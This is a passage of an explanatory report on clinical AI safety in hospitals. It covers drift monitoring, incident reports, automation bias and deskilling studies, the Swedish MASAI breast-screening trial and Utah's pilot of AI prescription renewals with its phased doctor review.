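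The calculation assumes that the hospital knows the true outcome for all 6,850 patients, including those the model did not flag. A hospital that follows up only its alerts can count correct alerts and false alarms but not missed cases, so it can't calculate sensitivity. A missed cancer may also take a year or more to be discovered, whereas grid operators can compare a demand forecast with actual demand within hours. And if doctors act on the alerts, a fall in sensitivity may mean that treatment is working, as in the kidney example.

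Hospitals can get faster warnings from data that don't depend on outcomes. In the laboratory example, the share of patients with no lactate result would jump on the first day. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends tracking missing values and how often clinicians override the model, along with its accuracy. A change in the inputs doesn't prove that the predictions have become worse, but it is a reason to check. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to set warning and stop thresholds in advance and to look for the cause before retraining. If the cause were the laboratory code, retraining would teach the model to work without lactate even though the results could be restored.

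Hospitals that want to monitor deployed models have little established practice to copy. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. The only guideline it found gave limited advice on measures and statistical methods. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) lists as open questions which measurements should trigger action and how to audit a model when outcomes are late or sparse.

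### Who is watching

Published evidence on how hospitals oversee AI tools is thin, but most of it suggests that oversight is limited. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Adoption has progressed since then, so the survey is a better guide to early practice than current practice.

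*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short article, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and early testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil does not name the review, and the article's title overstates the finding. Researchers often write up a project soon after launch, so a hospital may have continuing oversight that the study doesn't mention. Twelve studies are also too few to represent hospitals in general. A fairer reading is that clinicians' role after launch gets little attention in research, and probably in practice too.

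Clinicians who use a tool every day are often best placed to notice drift, but they need a way to report it. A nurse who thinks the alerts have been odd since the new analyser arrived has a useful clue. At FirstEnergy, the control-room operators and the computer staff each knew part of the explanation for more than half an hour before they shared it with each other.

### Recalls and incident reports

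When local monitoring fails, recalls and incident reports are meant to catch dangerous products. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delay or loss of function.

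About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That timing fits faults present at launch better than drift, which takes time to develop and differs from hospital to hospital. A low number of later recalls would not show that the devices stayed accurate, because a device is recalled only after someone detects a fault.

Incident reports cover more events but provide weaker evidence about each one. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters (2026) investigated several devices, including the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons treat chronic sinusitis. In 2021 its maker Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system would use a machine-learning algorithm. The device had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury.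 Reuters found that after the change, the agency received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

The alleged injuries include leaks of the fluid around the brain, punctured skulls and strokes, according to Gadget Review's *AI Enters the Operating Room*. Plaintiffs in two Texas lawsuits claim that the AI misled surgeons working near the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, and that the company rushed it to market with an accuracy goal of only 80 per cent. Integra, the device's current maker, denies any causal link between the AI and the injuries.

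The rise in reports justifies investigating, but it can't settle this dispute. The second period was longer than the first, though not by nearly enough to explain the increase. The number of operations matters more. If surgeons used the system ten times as often after 2021, we would expect a tenfold rise in reports even if safety hadn't changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report events they wouldn't have reported before.

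Individual cases are just as hard to judge. Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and major arteries, and some patients were injured long before surgeons had AI. To show that the software caused an injury, an investigator would need to know which version was running, whether the AI function was in use, where the screen showed the instrument and where the instrument really was. She would also have to judge whether the surgeon would have made the same cut without the software. Investigators typically can't answer these questions from an incident report unless the device stored the data at the time. Without those records, it is hard for anyone, including the maker, to prove whether the AI was at fault.

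Other makers in the Reuters investigation face claims that are easier to check. A June 2025 report alleged that Samsung's Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound scans, misidentified parts of a fetus's body. Samsung says there is no safety issue. Reports on Medtronic's heart monitors alleged that the AI missed abnormal heartbeats in 16 cases. An expert who has the stored scan or heart trace could check whether the software was wrong. Whether an error harmed the patient depends on what the clinician did next.

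In August 2026, ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, began asking specifically for reports of AI errors. Its free, confidential reporting network has run since 1972 and also accepts reports of errors that someone caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each submission, rather than just collecting unconfirmed reports, and tell the sender what they found. Their investigations still depend on what the hospital saved. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to inform manufacturers, healthcare providers, regulators and others concerned.

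ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31 per cent had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35 per cent weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output. The sample is small and gives little evidence of how often the tools fail. The unsure answers are more informative, because hospitals would expect people in these roles to know about wrong outputs.

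Voluntary reports work best for errors that someone can recognise immediately, such as a scan labelled with the wrong body part. They are poorly suited to detecting drift. If a model goes from missing 20 per cent of cases to missing 30 per cent, each additional miss looks like the ones staff already expect, so nobody has a particular reason to report it.

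## Whether clinicians catch AI errors and keep their skills

Hospitals often count on the clinicians who use an AI tool to catch its mistakes. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* describes such a plan in Britain's National Health Service for software that drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays. The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, has received assurances that a person will sign off each summary.

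A doctor's sign-off on an AI output protects the patient only if the doctor can spot mistakes in output that usually looks right, and can still do the task well enough unaided to judge the tool's work. Most of the evidence on spotting mistakes comes from laboratory tasks, where researchers know the right answer and no patient is at risk, rather than from working hospitals.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

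The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from newly developed AI software, but no such software existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

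| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct, so a department that looked only at ordinary cases would have had trouble telling which radiologists could catch a mistake. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones gave the right rating less than half the time.

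The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. An error rate of 30 per cent is also very high for a medical product. A more accurate tool would mislead radiologists less often but give them less practice in disagreeing with it, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger. A large Swedish trial has since tested real AI in breast screening.

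Experience gave more protection against AI errors in a later, smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. Some marks pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels. On those scans, inexperienced readers chose the lowest level of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI's marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

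The difference may arise because a mark on a scan directs the reader to a particular spot, which an expert can examine and dismiss, while a suggested BI-RADS rating is an overall judgement with nothing specific to check. But with only 30 readings in each group, chance could also explain much of the difference.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and explained any changes they made. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. These trainees may have felt surer without having learned anything new from the image.

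### Bad advice from a chatbot

Language models can give doctors reasoning as well as a rating, and a fluent argument may be harder to resist. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

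| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of bad advice, because half the cases in the second group contained no planted error. If those physicians did as well as the others on the cases without one, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62 per cent of the cases with bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably even larger.

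The course evidently did not fully protect physicians against AI errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. Another 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests whether a prompt can help 72 trained physicians match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

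The trial also does not show that physicians would have done better without AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a Saudi university, says accuracy fell relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group also had ChatGPT. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, involved 60 physicians, all with AI training, and KAUST reports that access to a model raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. If access helps that much, physicians whose AI is wrong in half the cases might still diagnose more accurately than physicians without AI. Nobody has shown this, and the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty.

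### Gains and losses from AI advice

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to bad advice. To judge whether the advice is worth having, a hospital also needs to know how often it corrects the doctor. Leaving aside cases where doctor and AI agree, or where both are wrong, the number of correct answers changes by

*ua* − *vb*

where *u* is the number of cases in which the doctor is wrong and the AI right, *a* is the share of those in which the doctor accepts the AI's answer, *v* is the number in which the doctor is right and the AI wrong, and *b* is the share of those in which the doctor gives in. Researchers who plant many errors make *v* large on purpose.

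In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors the AI made on its own. They built CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and citations.

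In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, and they switched to the correct answer in 110 of them (64.3 per cent). In another 48, they were initially right and CORA was wrong, and they abandoned the correct answer in 17 (35.4 per cent). They also changed six correct answers to wrong ones when CORA had been right. Overall, 37 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

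The same counts let us calculate how well CORA would have done alone, and how well a perfect reviewer would have done by always choosing correctly between the physician's first answer and CORA's.

| Method | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 692 | 94.0% |

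CORA made the physicians much more accurate, but they would have scored higher still by accepting every answer it gave, because their review introduced more errors than it corrected. The last row shows why a human check remains attractive: the physicians knew enough to correct about half of CORA's errors, but they didn't know when to overrule it.

These questions came from published collections that may have been in the model's training data, and physicians rarely have a list of possible answers in practice. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, CORA with a Llama 4 model was right only 62 per cent of the time. Chanda and colleagues also used Llama-4 Scout in the physician study, and it was well behind the best models. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, but physicians could find the remaining ones harder to recognise.

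Physicians who had the right answer when they saw a wrong one from CORA were much more likely to switch if its citations seemed to support it. They abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did, so they weren't simply deferring to the machine. These are small numbers, and nobody randomised which answers seemed well supported, so harder questions may account for some of the difference. Still, the result casts doubt on checking sources as a safeguard, because in those 15 decisions the physicians had looked at the sources and judged them convincing.

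*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other trials of language models that found similar patterns. In 2024 Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In 2025 they found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026 Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials. All three used test cases that already set out the facts of the patient's illness, so they don't measure what a doctor on a ward contributes by collecting those facts.

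The losses can also be very small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. Accuracy fell in 32 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.6 per cent), and 12 of those 32 met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

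The AI was wrong in 120 of those readings, so about one in ten of its errors caused this kind of harm. That is far better than the mammography result, although the measures differ. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating that followed a bad suggestion, including those the radiologist might have got wrong anyway. The pathologists also faced a real model's mistakes rather than ones chosen by an experimenter. A hospital should therefore be wary of applying the failure rate from one kind of task to another.

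### Errors that reach discharge summaries

A trial in a paediatric emergency department offers more direct evidence on the doctor's signature. The results are in a medRxiv preprint, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two groups. For one group, staff assembled discharge documents from templates as usual. For the other, they reviewed drafts by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

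Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. How well they caught the errors depended heavily on the type.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Caught by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Added information without support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

With only 22 errors of each type, the rates are uncertain. If the errors were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 61 to 93 per cent for unsupported additions and 13 to 48 per cent for abbreviations. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the types is probably real.

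Suppose a doctor's note reads "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and an AI draft says that the child's bowel sounds were normal. The doctor may miss the error because the sentence is fluent and medically plausible, and may even be true. An invented symptom is more likely to surprise a doctor who has just examined the child.

In total, clinicians missed 20 of the 44 errors, about one for every three AI drafts. Most drafts had some edits, so a hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been falsely reassured. Yesil recommends comparing the raw drafts with the final records to find the errors that people left in.

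Some errors remained, but reviewers found no serious ones in any of the 117 final records, and families understood the AI-assisted documents as well as the conventional ones. However, finding no serious errors in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent, which would be far too high for a busy department. The trial also took place at a single centre, and about a quarter of the children it randomised are missing from the analysis.

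Omissions are another kind of error, and probably a harder one to catch, because the draft contains no sentence for the doctor to object to. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that, of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42 per cent contained invented information and 47 per cent left out something clinically relevant. The potential for harm was low on average. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates shouldn't be read as current.

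Clinicians who edit an AI draft can produce a better note than they would from scratch, but they can also make the draft worse in some respects. In a South Korean study described in JUCM, an urgent-care journal, six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 patient cases with and without AI drafts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI-assisted notes scored higher than the manual ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20) and clinical usefulness (4.17 against 3.85), but lower than the unedited drafts for completeness (4.23 against 4.34). The physicians may have cut some details deliberately. With AI drafts, the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, leaving little time to compare a draft with the patient's record line by line.

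If clinicians review AI drafts more carefully, the drafts may save no time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, where 17 eye doctors prepared documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner on average, though the result was also compatible with taking half a minute longer, and they took longer on referral letters. Many hospitals adopt such tools to save time, and the easiest way for clinicians to save more is to check the drafts less carefully.

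Pilots on hospital wards show more about how staff use AI-drafted discharge summaries than about the mistakes they miss. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in a Dutch academic hospital copied AI text in 58.5 per cent of admissions. Traces of that text remained in only 29.1 per cent of final discharge letters, which suggests that clinicians often rewrote or discarded it. At Stanford, 11 hospital physicians used AI-drafted summaries for ten weeks. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the summaries had low potential for harm, and that the physicians had less burnout and saved some time. Less exhausted doctors might well be better reviewers, but a pilot of this size can't establish that.

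### Colonoscopy without the AI

A doctor who catches AI errors now may become less able to do so after several years of AI help. Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade when a machine did the work, and colonoscopy has become the main test of whether this happens in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

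In many randomised trials, doctors using AI found more polyps than doctors working alone. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reviews this evidence and finds the benefit clearest for very small polyps. Nobody yet knows whether finding these prevents deaths from cancer. Doctors using AI also remove 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless, and removing them adds cost and worry without preventing cancer.

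In a 2025 study in *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at Polish endoscopy centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this six-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

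Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, is one explanation. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that had never adopted AI. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, since age, sex and the reason for the examination all affect the rate. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in that period, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Detection might also have been falling already for an unrelated reason. Statistical adjustment can't fully rule out these explanations.

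There is at least a plausible mechanism for deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI's box might search less actively when working without AI.

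Pedersen and colleagues ran a longer test at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is less established than the adenoma rate, partly because doctors have to estimate polyp size by eye.

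| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced endoscopists' detection rate rose while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced group's 36.3 per cent in the last phase mostly reflects a change in who performed the colonoscopies, rather than lasting improvement. Three of the seven doctors, all with fairly low detection rates at the start, performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in that phase. If each doctor's rate had stayed the same as before, this change would still have raised the group's rate to 35.8 per cent.

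The experienced group's result is reassuring but inconclusive. In a comparison that adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Individual results also varied widely. By the researchers' count, six of the 13 endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, although some of these changes are based on very few colonoscopies.

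The studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others. The Norwegian doctors did their final set of examinations after they had stopped using AI completely, so they had time to return to old habits. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary, which would fit both results. Even temporary deskilling would be a problem for a hospital whose AI suddenly stopped working, because its doctors, like the Polish doctors, would have no time to readjust.

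A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, found no decline over three years in doctors' detection rates during colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates even improved faster. But ordinary practice over those years could have improved doctors' skills and hidden any loss caused by AI.

For now, the Polish result justifies continuing to measure doctors' performance without AI, but it is too weak to justify withdrawing a tool that helps them find more polyps. None of these studies resolves Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Even the "inexperienced" Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so they had learned the basic task without AI.

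### What nurses can overrule

Experiments usually give the clinician the final decision, but in a hospital the person who notices a problem may be unable to change the outcome. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) collects accounts of this from focus groups of nurses and from industry and news sources. The report was written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is strongly critical of the AI industry.

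Susan, a fictional nurse based on the nurses' combined experiences, meets at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift. She didn't want to work that night, but all week she couldn't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. A remote "virtual nurse" whose name she never learns interrupts her and tells her to check on another patient. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections.

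Susan has some influence over the charts, though checking them takes time she would rather spend with patients. She also knows what is wrong with the schedule but can't change it, so she lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They support this partly with a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns on the issue.

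Such evidence can show that a problem exists somewhere, but not how common it is. Nurses with complaints may be more willing to join a focus group, and a composite character combines into one night events that may have happened to many people over months. The accounts still cover a problem that the trials leave out, the difficulty of overriding a system, since a radiologist in an experiment can always type in a different rating. A hospital could check this complaint by asking night-shift staff who can overrule each system and then trying to reach that person.

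## Swedish breast screening and Utah prescription renewals

In most of the experiments on AI errors, a clinician looked at every case. Two newer programmes let software decide how much human attention a case receives. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, an AI score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. In Utah, a chatbot from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew a prescription, and the state plans for doctors eventually to review only a sample of its decisions. Both programmes give software part of a task that doctors used to do, but the Swedish researchers collected much better evidence on whether the handover was failing.

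### One reader or two

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The work is repetitive, since a radiologist may read hundreds of images a week and most show no sign of cancer. Programmes are also short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, even with two readers, screening in Germany found only about 70 to 72 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

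The Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used a commercial neural network, Transpara, to give each examination a risk score. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, so the software never cleared a mammogram by itself. According to Lund University, it also marked suspicious findings on the image to help the radiologists.

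About 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a drop of 45 per cent, which is close to the 44.2 per cent reduction in reading workload measured in the trial.

If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the image, without the safeguard of a second reading. That radiologist may also be prone to automation bias.

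### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and later excluded 19. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers to find. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

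| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent). In each group, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. An interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. That difference was not quite statistically significant, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

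### Interval cancers and silent misses

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next is due, for instance because the woman felt a lump. In MASAI the term also covered cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are the main test of a system that decides which images get less attention. If the software gives a tumour a low score and the only radiologist sees nothing, the clinic tells the woman that no cancer was found. The clinic gets no error message or complaint, and its records list her as healthy until she is diagnosed. The detection rate might not reveal the problem either. It could rise if the programme found more small, slow-growing tumours while missing more fast-growing ones, and only a rise in interval cancers would then show the harm.

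Some interval cancers are unavoidable, because the tumour grew after the mammogram or was invisible on it. A clinic can't distinguish these from missed cancers by counting its interval cancers, but a randomised comparison doesn't need to, because both groups should have about the same number of unavoidable ones.

The drawback is how long this takes. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years, so the researchers had to wait about two years after the last woman was screened in December 2022. They published almost five years after the first woman joined. A region that had adopted the software because of the early detection figures would have used it for years before learning whether it was missing dangerous cancers.

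The result is reassuring but less precise than the size of the trial suggests. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio between the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent (the non-inferiority margin), so the result passed narrowly. It rules out a large increase in interval cancers but doesn't establish that AI reduces them, and an expert panel makes the same point in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An 18 per cent increase would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

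The types of interval cancer are also evidence against a hidden trade-off. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89), fewer that were large or advanced (38 versus 48) and fewer outside the least aggressive subtype (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and the numbers are small enough that chance could have affected the differences.

The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation because it counts only known cancers. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement comes from the extra detections. Some of those tumours would have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have harmed the woman. The European panel sees a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph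 nodes. That is plausible but not conclusive, since a cancer that would never have caused harm can also be small. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Women whose mammograms get a low AI score can still be diagnosed with cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI system on past examinations that included 1,254 known cancers, scoring each examination from 1 to 10. The system gave a 10 to 93 per cent of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40 per cent of the 305 interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. It gave 23 of the interval cancers the lowest score.

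If only examinations scored 10 had been given two readers, 69 of the cancers found at screening in the Norwegian sample would have had a single reader. For 21 of those, only one of the two original radiologists had flagged the image. If the single reader were equally likely to be either of them, the programme would have missed ten or eleven cancers, about 1 per cent of those found at screening. Extra detections elsewhere could easily outweigh this small loss, as they seem to have done in Sweden.

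### One country and one product

MASAI tested one product in one national programme, against a standard of two readers. In a country where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the same software would supplement that radiologist instead of replacing a second one. The Korean study AI-STREAM examined that arrangement and found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection was 1.04 times the usual rate (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). *Ten Years* calculates a combined result for the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

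Routine use in Germany and Denmark has also gone well. In the German national programme, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer women had to return for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. Neither study was randomised, and the detection figures cover only cancers found at screening, so they don't show how many were missed.

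Drift or a new version of the software could change the results after a trial ends, and a single clinic would struggle to notice. At the MASAI control group's rate, a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year should expect about 35 interval cancers. A 20 per cent increase would bring that to 42, but chance alone often produces a difference of seven. Regions would have to combine their data for several years to detect such an increase.

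### How the chatbot renews a prescription

MedCity News (2026) reported that Utah became the first American state to let an AI system handle routine prescription renewals autonomously in January 2026. A 2024 state law lets officials waive particular rules for a company that wants to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, it has signatures from October 2025.

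The agreement lists 192 medicines. Some are mild, such as vitamin E and melatonin, but others include antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. Controlled substances are excluded. The AI can only renew an existing prescription, at the same dose, for 30, 60 or 90 days.

A patient proves her identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the label, matches the name and checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the prescription goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*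 (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac.

The software must pass the case to a doctor licensed in Utah if the database shows a different dose, the information conflicts, the case is complex, or the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

### From every case to a sample

The agreement hands over the decision in three phases.

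| Phase | Renewals | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes out |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent each month |

Doctors begin in the loop, reviewing every renewal, and later move to auditing. Starting with full review is sensible, but 250 patients is a small sample. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. If they found none among all 1,250 patients, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24 per cent.

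The last phase is poor at catching rare errors because it checks only a sample of renewals, and patients already have their pills by then. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and five are unsafe, a 5 per cent sample has a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10 per cent sample has a 41 per cent chance.

Accounts of the phases differ. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would be stricter than 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, which would be much looser than reviewing all of them. The state can amend the plan in writing, so both accounts may reflect later changes.

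The plan also sets no thresholds for starting the next phase or requiring a halt, although it specifies what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. State officials say only that the system must first show consistent safety. The MASAI researchers, by contrast, set their 20 per cent margin before they knew the result.

### Agreement with Doctronic's doctors

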